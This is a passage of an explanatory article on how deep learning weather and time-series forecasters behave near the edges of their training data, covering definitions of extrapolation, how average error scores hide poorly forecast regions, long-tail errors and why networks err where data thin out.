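# Deep learning forecasters near the edges of their training data

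## When is a forecast at the edge of the training data?

Deep learning forecasting uses neural networks to predict quantities such as temperature, river flow or electricity demand from past data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the function on past cases, compares the outputs with what actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The network's rule for predicting tomorrow's weather from today's therefore comes from these examples, without anyone writing it down.

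Training data covers some kinds of weather better than others. A few decades of records contain thousands of mild spring days but only a few days of the most severe weather. When the data contains few examples of a kind of weather, a forecaster's error on it can be far larger than its average test score suggests. Researchers disagree about how badly this affects today's weather models, partly because "outside the training data" has at least four meanings, and a case that is outside the data under one meaning is often inside it under another.

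### A forecaster and its scores

Weather is the best-studied example. Forecasting centres have long relied on physics-based models, which solve equations for the atmosphere on a grid instead of learning its evolution from data. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), particularly its single high-resolution run, HRES.

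*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the equations with a neural network of 36.7 million parameters. The network takes in the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 values (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, most of them at 37 levels) at each of 1,038,240 grid points, for a total of 235,680,480. For a ten-day forecast, the program runs the network forty times, feeding each output back in as input for the next run, a process called a rollout.

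The training examples come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, because nobody has measured the atmosphere at a million evenly spaced points every six hours. Most AI weather models train on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. In *WeatherBench 2*, the paper on a widely used benchmark for these models, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) warn that ERA5 is itself a model simulation, closer to the truth for some variables than for others, and that its rainfall sometimes differs a lot from rain gauge measurements.

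Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 reanalysis data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. They trained it to minimise the squared difference between forecast and reanalysis, at first over a single six-hour step and by the end over twelve steps, or three days. They then tested it on data from 2018 onward, which they had kept out of training. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

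That comparison rests on the root mean square error, or RMSE. For forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ in $n$ cases, RMSE and its simpler companion, bias, are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2}, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i).$$

RMSE squares each error, which removes its sign and gives large errors extra weight. Bias is the average of the signed errors, so it shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. Errors of +1, −1 and −3 degrees give an RMSE of about 1.9 and a bias of −1. In global comparisons, Rasp and colleagues also weight each grid cell by its area, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

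A single number per place and time leaves out the uncertainty. The atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting state grow, and even a perfect model faces a range of possible outcomes. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time (typically 10 to 100 of them) that together represent a probability distribution. The standard score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

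$$\text{CRPS}(F, o) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le z\}\right]^2 dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{o \le z\}$ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower is better. With $M$ ensemble members $f_1, \dots, f_M$ the usual estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|f_m - o| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}|f_m - f_k|,$$

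the average miss minus a credit for spread. Suppose three members predict 20, 22 and 24 degrees and the outcome is 25. The average miss is 3, the credit is 1.33, and the CRPS is 1.67. A lone forecast of 22 would score 3, because for a single forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error. GraphCast issues single forecasts. Many newer AI systems issue ensembles, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compare four of them with the IFS ensemble.

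### What "outside" can mean

The simplest test uses one variable. A case is outside the training range if its value is lower than the lowest or higher than the highest in the training data. This is rare for any given variable when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. With 1,000 independent training cases and one new case, each of the 1,001 values is equally likely to be the highest and equally likely to be the lowest, so the new value falls outside the range with probability 2/1001, or about 0.2%. Out-of-range values can be more common when the distribution changes. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that hot records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

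The ranges of individual variables don't show how the variables vary together. For example, two weather stations a few kilometres apart might each have recorded temperatures from 0 to 30 °C in the training data, but never differed by more than 3 degrees. If a new case has 5 °C at one station and 25 °C at the other, both readings are within range, but the 20-degree difference is unlike anything in the data. A broken thermometer would be a plausible explanation.

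Checking against the convex hull detects this case. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the two values in every training pair differ by at most 3 degrees, so do the two values in any weighted average of those pairs. The new pair's values differ by 20 degrees, so it lies outside the hull even though each value is well within its own range.

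Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, draw both boundaries for August temperature and wind at one grid point in California. The two ranges form a rectangle, and the hull is a smaller shape inside it. Any point outside the rectangle is also outside the hull, but a point near a corner of the rectangle can be inside the rectangle and still outside the hull. Computing hulls becomes impractical with many variables, so the team used the rectangle.

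Those corners can make forecasts fail. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it then failed to forecast such storms. The training data still included very low pressures and very high winds from storms outside the tropics, but it no longer contained the tropical combination of the two, in which low pressure and strong wind are closely linked.

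The hull can contain large holes, so a point inside it may still be far from every training case. On an exposed ridge where the wind is always strong but can come from any direction, a plot of the eastward against the northward wind is a ring. A calm day falls in the middle of the ring, inside the hull but far from the training data. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper about mixtures of environmental exposures, notes more generally that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data.

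Density deals with holes. A common estimate puts a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ training cases $x_i$ and averages their heights at the new case $x$:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_h(x - x_i).$$

A case is outside the training data if its estimated density, $\hat{p}(x)$, falls below a chosen threshold. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) favours density because it naturally handles sparse and irregularly shaped regions. It also describes earlier work that used density estimates to show that many published tests presented as extrapolation had test cases in regions with plenty of training data.

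The remaining definition uses the distance to the nearest training case, $\min_i \lVert x - x_i\rVert$. This is easy to state but can mislead, because the distance depends on the units. Pressure in pascals will outweigh temperature in degrees unless someone rescales them. The distance also compares maps point by point, so two weather maps that show the same storm 200 kilometres apart can be very far from each other.

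An edge is a part of the data space where training cases are sparse and lie mostly on one side of the case being forecast. A hole is also sparse but has training cases all around it, so neither density nor distance distinguishes the two. The calm day on the ridge is in a hole. A day hotter than nearly every training day is at an edge because nearly all the training cases are cooler, even if one old heatwave keeps it within the training range. Extrapolation means forecasting for a case outside the training data, so the term is fairly imprecise unless the writer defines "outside".

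### With many variables, almost everything is outside

Go back to the 0.2%, and suppose a case now consists of 1,000 independent variables. The chance that it stays within all 1,000 ranges is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.135,$$

so it leaves at least one of them about 86% of the time. Nothing strange has happened. The new case comes from exactly the same distribution as the training cases and is, in any ordinary sense, typical.

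The hull is an even stricter test than the ranges. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of the variables is higher there than in every training case, so the hull checks every possible direction instead of only 1,000. In this example, the 1,000 training points span a flat of at most 999 dimensions. That flat has no volume in a 1,000-dimensional space, so a new case with continuous values will miss it, and therefore the hull, with probability one. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves the term "extrapolation" for points outside the hull but still on the flat, and uses "hyperpolation" for points off the flat. By that standard GraphCast constantly hyperpolates, since some 57,000 training states cannot span a space of 235 million dimensions.

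Real weather variables are far from independent. If all 1,000 were perfectly correlated, the 86% would fall to 0.2%. But the globe is large, and the heat records that Zhang and colleagues count over land in 2020 average about 220 of 244,450 grid cells at each of the two times a day they checked.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this geometry to make an argument about machine learning as a whole in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi on points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost surely outside if $N$ is smaller. The result holds in the limit, so the threshold is only a rough guide for any particular $d$. It is about 50,000 points at 42 dimensions, close to the number of states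 in GraphCast's training data, and 11 trillion at 100 dimensions.

The number of training points needed to keep new ones inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. This holds even when a few underlying numbers can describe the data, as may be true of photographs and weather maps because they follow many regularities. Balestriero and colleagues tested this by sampling points along a curve, which has a single underlying dimension, and winding the curve through more and more dimensions. The number of points needed still grew exponentially. When they confined the data to a four-dimensional flat subspace, adding further dimensions around it made no difference.

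They also looked at real images from ImageNet, a standard collection, using a million of them for training. A trained network describes each photograph by 512 internal numbers. When 10 of those numbers were picked at random, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, the share fell to 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason: in high dimensions, nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its boundary. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius holds more than 99.99% of the volume, which leaves hardly any interior for a new case to fall in.

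Image classifiers get most of their test images right even though practically all of those images are outside the convex hull of the training data, so it seems the hull cannot be what separates easy cases from hard ones. This does not show that extrapolation is harmless. A typical new case is outside the hull in some arbitrary direction, probably by a little and probably in a way that hardly affects the forecast. A heatwave five degrees beyond anything in the data is outside in the direction people care about most, yet both cases are simply labeled extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude by calling for geometric definitions that better match how well models generalize.

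One refinement is to measure how far a case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* found that most test images lie considerably outside the hull, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extent as "significant yet limited". *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses an enlarged hull for people who optimise over a fitted model and want to stay where it is trustworthy, because the plain hull may be too conservative.

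A forecast far outside the training data is not necessarily a hard one. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study models trained on inputs from a box and tested on inputs from a larger one. The standard guarantees bound the test error by the training-distribution error plus the distance between the two distributions. If each of $d$ sides grows by $\delta$, that distance grows like $\delta\sqrt{d}$, so with many variables the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful. But in their experiments, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a simulated fluid flow, the error in the larger box kept falling as they added training cases from the smaller one, though more slowly than the error inside the smaller box. They prove that this must happen for certain methods if the target function is extremely smooth and each successive variable matters less. It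 is doubtful that the atmosphere meets these conditions, since condensation, for example, starts abruptly at saturation.

### Edges in the input and edges in the outcome

All the definitions so far apply most naturally to the input, the state from which the forecast starts. A forecasting office already knows that state when it issues the forecast, so it can compare the state with the training data using any of these definitions and attach a warning if the case looks unfamiliar.

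An outcome can also be at an edge if it is a record, meaning that it goes beyond the most extreme value for the same place and time of year in a stated reference period. Forecasters can check this only after they observe the outcome.

Unfamiliar inputs and record-breaking outcomes need not coincide. Suppose the atmosphere is in a familiar summer pattern, from which tomorrow's maximum temperature at some town follows a normal distribution with mean 36 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The chance of breaking the record is then 2.3%, or about one day in 44. The input on that day looks like the input on the other 43, so a large forecast error does not prove that an unfamiliar input caused it. An arrangement of winds with no precedent in the training data may also lead to a mild afternoon, which a list of record-breaking days will not include.

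Records are also local and seasonal, while an AI weather model trains on data from the whole globe and the whole year. A January afternoon can break the January heat record at a place that is much hotter every July. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble conditions from somewhere else in the training data, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record.

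Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction from an input far from the training inputs, but they select their record-breaking cases by the weather at the time the forecast is for. In a two-day forecast, the input is the state of the atmosphere two days before the record. This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because the forecaster works in six-hour steps and uses each step's output as the next input. A forecast heading toward a record passes through near-record states, so the forecaster can start from a familiar state and reach the edge of its training data partway through the forecast.

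Whether the edge is defined by the input or by the outcome affects which models score better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models typically score better when only cases in which an extreme occurred are counted, and that AI models generally score better when false alarms are penalized more than misses. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoid selecting by outcome in their main scores. They set a threshold for each place, month and hour beforehand, using the climate of 1979 to 2017, and then score every forecast against it, including those for days without an extreme.

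## How can a good average score hide a bad region?

Any of these ways of marking off an edge divides the test cases into regions. The overall squared error is then the average of the regions' squared errors, each weighted by the region's share of the cases. To see why, let region $r$ contain $n_r$ of the $n$ test cases, and group the sum inside the RMSE formula by region:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}\sum_{i \in r}(f_i - o_i)^2 = \sum_{r}\frac{n_r}{n}\,\text{RMSE}_r^2.$$

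$\text{RMSE}_r$ is the regional error. A region with 0.5% of the cases gets 0.5% of the weight, however much damage its weather does.

Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1.00 everywhere. Model B has an RMSE of 0.97 on 99.5% of cases and 3.00 on the other 0.5%, which lie at the edge. B's overall RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.995 \times 0.97^2 + 0.005 \times 3.00^2} = \sqrt{0.936 + 0.045} \approx 0.99.$$

So B ranks first, because in the average its 3% improvement on ordinary cases outweighs an error at the edge that is three times as large as A's.

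For any two models, let $p$ be the edge's share of the cases, and write $A_c$, $B_c$ for their RMSEs on common cases and $A_e$, $B_e$ for those at the edge. B has the better overall score when

$$(1-p)\,(A_c^2 - B_c^2) > p\,(B_e^2 - A_e^2).$$

The left side is what B gains on common cases, and the right side is what it loses at the edge. If A's error is the same everywhere and B's common error is $a$ times A's, the two models tie when B's edge error is $b$ times A's, with

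$$b = \sqrt{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(1-a^2)}.$$

The table gives this break-even ratio for a few cases.

| Edge's share of cases | B 1% better elsewhere | B 3% better elsewhere | B 10% better elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 |

With an edge share of 0.5%, B's edge error could reach 3.6 times A's before the overall scores were equal. If B's edge error instead stays at 3.00 and the edge share grows, B has the better overall score until the share reaches 0.73%.

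If the numbers in the example were mean absolute errors, which give large errors no extra weight, B's error at the edge could be almost seven times A's and the two would still tie.

These shares are realistic for weather. A tropical cyclone with a radius of 500 kilometres covers about 0.15% of the Earth's surface. A model with 3% lower error than a rival everywhere else can have six times the rival's error inside the storm and still match its global RMSE for that day. A score computed only around the storm can therefore differ greatly from the global one. Sun and colleagues' models had about equal global scores whether or not their training data included the strongest cyclones.

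### Averages inside averages

Published scores usually average over several things at once, including place and time. A kind of storm that covers 2% of the map on 5% of the days therefore gets only 0.1% of the weight in a yearly global score. Even GraphCast's 1,380 comparisons with HRES are each averaged over the whole globe and many dates. A count of wins also ignores the size of each difference, so a small win counts as much as a large loss.

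*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) computed separate RMSEs for 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four income groups, and land and water, rather than averaging over all places. It used the 2020 forecasts of six AI weather models, including GraphCast, for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere. All six models had unequal errors on every split, and the gap between the best and worst groups widened quickly beyond a lead time of three days. Removing outlying groups made the gaps only slightly smaller.

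Averaging over lead times would also have hidden changes in where the models did worst. At 12 hours, most of the models did worst in low-income countries, but by 48 hours every model's error rose with national income. The models generally did better over land than over water, but by day nine all except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature worse over land.

Masi and Balestriero call these gaps unfair and leave their causes to later work. Geography probably explains much of the income result, since most rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where the weather changes more from day to day than in the tropics. Each country's RMSE also averages over ordinary and extreme days, so it doesn't isolate errors near the edges of the training data. But the study does show that users can't judge from a global RMSE how well a model works in one place.

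Some test sets contain hardly any edge cases. If a random 20% of the cases go into the test set, the most extreme case has a one in five chance of being among them. The other 80% of the time, no test case exceeds the training maximum, however large the dataset is. If a region has 0.5% of the cases, a test set of 1,000 contains about five from it. An RMSE computed from five cases is uncertain by roughly 30%, even if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

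Random splits also make the model look better than it is on the edge cases they do include. Weather persists from day to day, so if the Wednesday of a heatwave is in the test set and the Tuesday and Thursday are in the training data, the model has already trained on nearly the same case. Splitting by date, as Lam and colleagues did with GraphCast, prevents most of this. But a test period of a year or two may not contain much extreme weather.

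### Rankings that change with the condition

Scores for business and economic forecasts are averaged even more, first over time steps, then over lead times, then over thousands of unrelated series. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, tested how much this averaging hides. They used 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series from past forecasting competitions, containing nearly 15 million observations in total, and held back the end of each series (18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years) for testing.

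They compared one neural network, NHITS, with six classical methods. They trained a separate NHITS network on all the series in each combination of collection and frequency, but fitted the classical methods to each series individually. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values in which older values count less. ETS adds trend and season to simple exponential smoothing, and Theta combines it with a long-term trend. The seasonal naive method repeats the last value from the same season.

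The error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or SMAPE:

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f_i - o_i|}{(|f_i| + |o_i|)/2}.$$

SMAPE makes large and small series comparable, but it cannot exceed 200%. A forecast ten times too high scores 164%, and one a hundred times too high scores 196%, so SMAPE barely distinguishes a large error from a much larger one.

NHITS had the best average score, yet it beat Theta on only about 50% of the series, so its wins must have been larger than its losses. NHITS also had the best expected shortfall (the average error over the 5% of series where a method does worst), which fits this explanation.

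*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) extended the same team's earlier comparison, testing 24 methods, 12 of them neural networks, on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. The table shows the best methods under each condition.

| Condition | 2024 comparison | 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All series | NHITS | NHITS |
| One step ahead | NHITS about level with Theta and ETS | ETS and Theta |
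| Last step of the forecast | NHITS | NHITS |
| Hard series | NHITS, by a smaller margin | Simple exponential smoothing, then ETS and Theta |
| Anomalous observations | ETS, with NHITS second | Several methods ahead of NHITS, among them ETS, Theta and another neural network |

In the 2024 comparison, an observation is anomalous if it falls outside the 99% prediction interval of the seasonal naive method. NHITS had the best average score and the best worst-case results overall. But on the anomalous observations, which departed most from the past, simple exponential smoothing and Theta both beat it on expected shortfall.

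The result for hard series is less settled. A series counts as hard if the seasonal naive method forecast it badly, and the team changed the cut-off from the worst 5% of series to the worst 10%. They also dropped the yearly series, shortened the monthly forecasts from 18 steps to 12 and tuned the networks. The two papers don't show which change made NHITS lose its lead. In 2025, NHITS still had the best expected shortfall within the hard group. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a poor average over all series but was second only to NHITS in expected shortfall.

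These comparisons are good evidence that rankings depend on the condition, but weaker evidence about the edge of the training data. NHITS was trained on thousands of series, so a jump that is anomalous for one series may resemble jumps in others. The researchers also identify anomalies by their outcomes, not their inputs.

### The long tail of forecast errors

A researcher can sort all the errors by size and look at the worst ones, instead of choosing conditions beforehand. Kozerawski, Sharan and Yu (2022) did this for electricity use, road traffic, pedestrians and cars in *Taming the Long Tail of Deep Probabilistic Forecasting*. In each case, most errors were small and a few were very large, a pattern known as a long tail.

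For cars, the error was the distance between the predicted and actual final positions, counting only the best of 20 guesses per car. The stronger of the two basic models had an average error of 0.34, but one case in a hundred had an error of 3.34 or more, about ten times the average, and the worst was 11.42. The hardest examples involved high speeds and sharp turns, which is when a self-driving car most needs the forecast.

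For electricity and traffic they used DeepAR, a neural network that outputs a probability distribution, and scored it by normalized deviation, the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. A score of 0.05 means the errors add up to 5% of the quantity being forecast. On electricity, DeepAR's normalized deviation was 0.08 at the 95th percentile, 0.44 at the 99th and 4.15 in the worst case.

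The mean and the percentiles for traffic can't be compared directly, though the gap between them looks even wider, with a mean of 0.17 and a 99th percentile of 32. If one case in a hundred has an error of at least 32, those cases alone push a plain average to 0.32 or higher. The reported mean is probably the total error divided by the total traffic, while the percentiles are based on each case's own ratio, which can be huge for a quiet stretch of road with almost no cars. It is safer to compare percentiles with each other than with the mean.

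Kozerawski and colleagues then asked where the tail comes from. Rare events in the data are an obvious candidate, so they built a dataset without any. It consists of 100 sine waves, each with its own random frequency and starting point, and the task is to predict the next eight values from the last eight. There is no noise. Three successive values of a sine wave normally determine all the later ones, since

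$$y_{t+1} = 2\cos(2\pi\nu)\,y_t - y_{t-1},$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency. A perfect forecaster would make no errors here, so all the error belongs to the model.

DeepAR still produced a long tail of errors. Its mean error was 0.05, but its 99th percentile was 0.59 and its worst case was 1.57. A simple linear autoregression, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, had a mean error of 1.23, a 99th percentile of 2.93 and a worst case of 3.13. Kozerawski and colleagues conclude that the neural network caused the tail, since neither the data nor the autoregression had one. They suggest that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, led DeepAR to fit the easy waves too closely at the expense of the hard ones, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

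DeepAR's long tail is less damning than it sounds, because DeepAR had a lower error than the autoregression at every percentile in the results, including the maximum. Its tail is long only compared with its own small typical error. The autoregression had no tail because its error was high nearly everywhere. On average, it did worse than forecasting zero every time, which would score exactly 1 on this measure. On two noisy datasets from the same study, the autoregression had the extreme misses. With noise that occasionally produces very large values, its worst error was 2,114, compared with 2.0 for DeepAR.

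The sine experiment shows that a neural network can be accurate on most cases and still fail badly on a few, even when the data contains no rare values and every case is perfectly predictable. A mean of 0.05 doesn't reveal those failures. The experiment doesn't show that neural networks fail worse than simple methods on hard cases.

### When the average is worse than the typical case

An average can also make a forecaster look worse than it usually is. If 999 of 1,000 forecasts miss by 1 degree and one misses by 100, the median absolute error is 1 degree and the mean absolute error is 1.1, but the RMSE is 3.3. Someone who read only the RMSE would think the forecaster routinely misses by three degrees.

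That noisy dataset is a real example. The autoregression's mean normalized deviation there was 1.94, while its 95th percentile was 1.17, so at least 95% of the cases were better than the mean.

Koyuncu, DeVries and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with electricity data in *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations*. When they extended their forecasts from 336 steps to 720, the mean squared error rose from 0.54 to 9.5, but the mean absolute error rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. They attribute this to outliers. By a rough calculation, missing about one value in a thousand by 96 units would raise both averages by these amounts if everything else stayed the same. Two rival models had mean squared errors of 9.4 and 10.2 at the same forecast length, so the cause is probably a few unusual stretches of data rather than any one network.

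Sometimes an outlier comes from the way the score is calculated. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides a model's error by the error that a naive forecast made on the series' past. If the series hardly ever changed, the naive error is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that one of 47 electricity series, a nearly constant series of Danish hydropower, raised the group's mean MASE to the order of a million for two neural models, although their typical performance on the group was unremarkable. Ranking the models on each series and averaging the ranks led to the same conclusion with or without the Danish series.

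Other benchmarks use similar protections. *TS-Fault* (2026), which tests forecasters on corrupted data, ranks their robustness by median deterioration because a few extreme cases dominate the mean. *fev-bench* (2025) reports how often each model beats another and combines relative errors with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary mean.

Even the two most common error measures, absolute and squared error, can rank models differently. *QuitoBench* (2026) compared models on 232,200 forecasting instances, and the same model had the lowest error by both measures in only 54.4% of them. Over the whole benchmark, the two rankings were much more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.73 and the same model in first place.

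Medians and ranks are unsuitable for finding a bad region because they ignore rare large errors. This makes them sensible when an outlier comes from a broken meter or division by almost zero. If model B's RMSE at the edge rose from 3 to 300, its median error would hardly change, and its win rate against A could fall by at most half a percentage point, since only 0.5% of the cases changed. Its overall RMSE, however, would rise from 0.99 to about 21.

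## Why does a neural network err where its data thin out and end?

Training on squared error gives rare cases little weight, which helps to create regions where the network predicts badly. An average test score gives those cases the same low weight, so it hides the bad regions. Low weight is only part of the explanation, because errors tend to grow towards the edge of the data even for methods far simpler than a neural network. For these simpler methods, the size of the errors is easy to work out.

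### Lines and local averages

Take $n$ points spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1. Each outcome is a true straight line plus random noise with variance $s^2$. A line fitted by least squares will miss the true one slightly because of the noise, and the variance of its value at $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 + 3x^2\right).$$

In the variance of the fitted line, $(1 + 3x^2)s^2/n$, the 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre, and the $3x^2$ from uncertainty about its slope. A slope error has no effect at the centre, and its effect grows in proportion to the distance from there. The variance is $s^2/n$ at the centre, $4s^2/n$ at the edge and $13s^2/n$ at $x = 2$. With 100 points and noise of 1 degree, the line is typically off by 0.10 degrees at the centre, 0.20 at the edge and 0.36 at $x = 2$.

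A line has only two adjustable numbers. More flexible curves predict much less accurately outside the data, even though the true line is a special case of each of them. The table gives the variances of their predictions in multiples of $s^2/n$.

| Fitted curve | Centre | Edge ($x = 1$) | Outside ($x = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Quadratic | 2.25 | 9 | 164 |
| Cubic | 2.25 | 16 | 2,187 |

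With the same 100 points, noise alone gives the cubic a typical error of 0.15 degrees at the centre and 4.7 degrees at $x = 2$.

These points are as dense at the edge as in the middle, which is a favourable assumption because real data usually thin out. A local average, which predicts the mean outcome of the training cases in a window around the new case, has variance $s^2/m$ when the window holds $m$ cases. If the cases follow a normal distribution, a narrow window three standard deviations from the mean holds about one ninetieth as many cases as a window of the same width at the centre, so the typical error from noise is about 9.5 times as large.

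Local averages are also biased at a boundary. Let the truth be $f(x) = x$ with no noise, and let the window be 0.2 wide. At $x = 0.5$ the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the average is 0.5, which is correct. At $x = 1$ there are no cases to the right, so the window runs from 0.8 to 1 and the average is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. A million more cases in the same window would still give 0.9. For temperature, this bias makes forecasts too cool on the hottest days and too warm on the coldest.

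In this example, fitting a short line inside the window instead of taking an average removes the bias. But the forecast then lies at the end of the line, where its variance is four times that of the average over the same cases.

### How much carries over to networks

A trained network is neither a line nor a local average, but its output can be written in a related form. Pedro Domingos showed in 2020 that training by gradient descent, in the limit of tiny steps, adds up weighted corrections from the training cases. For squared error, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, give the formula as

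$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T \big(y_n - f_t(x_n)\big)\,K_t(x, x_n)\,dt.$$

Here $f_t$ is the network after training for a time $t$, and $y_n - f_t(x_n)$ is its remaining error on training case $n$. The weight $K_t(x, x_n)$ is the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its parameters at the two inputs. It is large and positive when parameter changes that raise the output at $x_n$ also raise it at $x$, so correcting the forecast at $x_n$ moves the forecast at $x$ in the same direction.

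Guo and colleagues extend the result to training with finite steps and random batches, as is done in practice. Their version holds for the expected output, up to a small remainder, and requires a smooth network, which rules out one of the most common types.

Like a local average, the formula builds a forecast from training cases weighted by similarity, and at an edge most of the similar cases may lie on one side. But the weights can be negative, don't have to sum to one, and don't have to fade with distance. For the straight line $a + bx$, the weight between $x$ and $x'$ is $1 + xx'$. At $x = 2$, a training case at 1 gets a weight of 3, and one at −1 gets a weight of −1. Such weights let a line continue a trend past the highest outcome in its data, which no average can do. The formula also compares gradients rather than inputs, so a case whose inputs are far from the training data may still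 have a gradient similar to those of many training cases.

The exact values of 0.1 and 4 therefore don't carry over to neural networks. The variance argument applies most directly to extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move in training, because these behave like linear models with a huge number of fixed features. Even then, the ratio between edge and centre depends on the features. More generally, a network still has less information to correct its slope at an edge, and a slope error matters more the further out the forecast is.

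Thin data causes errors even without noise. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs with one input is a chain of straight pieces, and with many inputs it is a patchwork of flat ones. If a piece of width $h$ meets a smooth curve at both ends, the gap between them is at most

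$$\frac{h^2}{8}\max|f''|,$$

where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. For $x^2$ this comes to $h^2/4$, or 0.06 for pieces half a unit wide and 0.25 for pieces one unit wide.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve ReLUs, whose piecewise linear output can have at most twelve breakpoints. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the breakpoints. Where data are sparse, training has few points to guide that placement, and the network can fit a long straight piece where the true function curves.

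### Past the last training case

A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer has the form

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i).$$

Each unit switches on or off at a single breakpoint. Beyond the outermost breakpoint no unit switches, so the function is a straight line whose slope is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the units that are on. Bending at the right place beyond the edge of the data would not reduce the training error, because there are no training cases there to fit.

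Other networks replace the ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function, such as tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, or the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. Far from the data, each unit's output is close to one of these limits, so the network's output levels off at a constant. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of a single-input network of any depth approaches this constant exponentially fast. The proof concerns what happens as $x$ goes to infinity, and its constants depend on the trained network, although their summary places the levelling-off at the border of the training data. A tanh network can keep rising for some distance past that border. The LSTM, a network that flood forecasters often use, has a limit on its output for a similar reason.

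The curve $x^2$, fitted between −3 and 3, shows what these continuations cost. At $x = 3$ the curve has height 9 and slope 6, so a network that matches both and then carries straight on predicts $9 + 6(x - 3) = 6x - 9$. Its error is

$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x - 3)^2,$$

which is 1 at $x = 4$ and 9 at $x = 6$. The next table compares this with two constants, the value at the edge and the mean over the training range.

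| $x$ | Truth | Straight on | Error | Stay at 9 | Error | Training mean, 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 3 | 22 |
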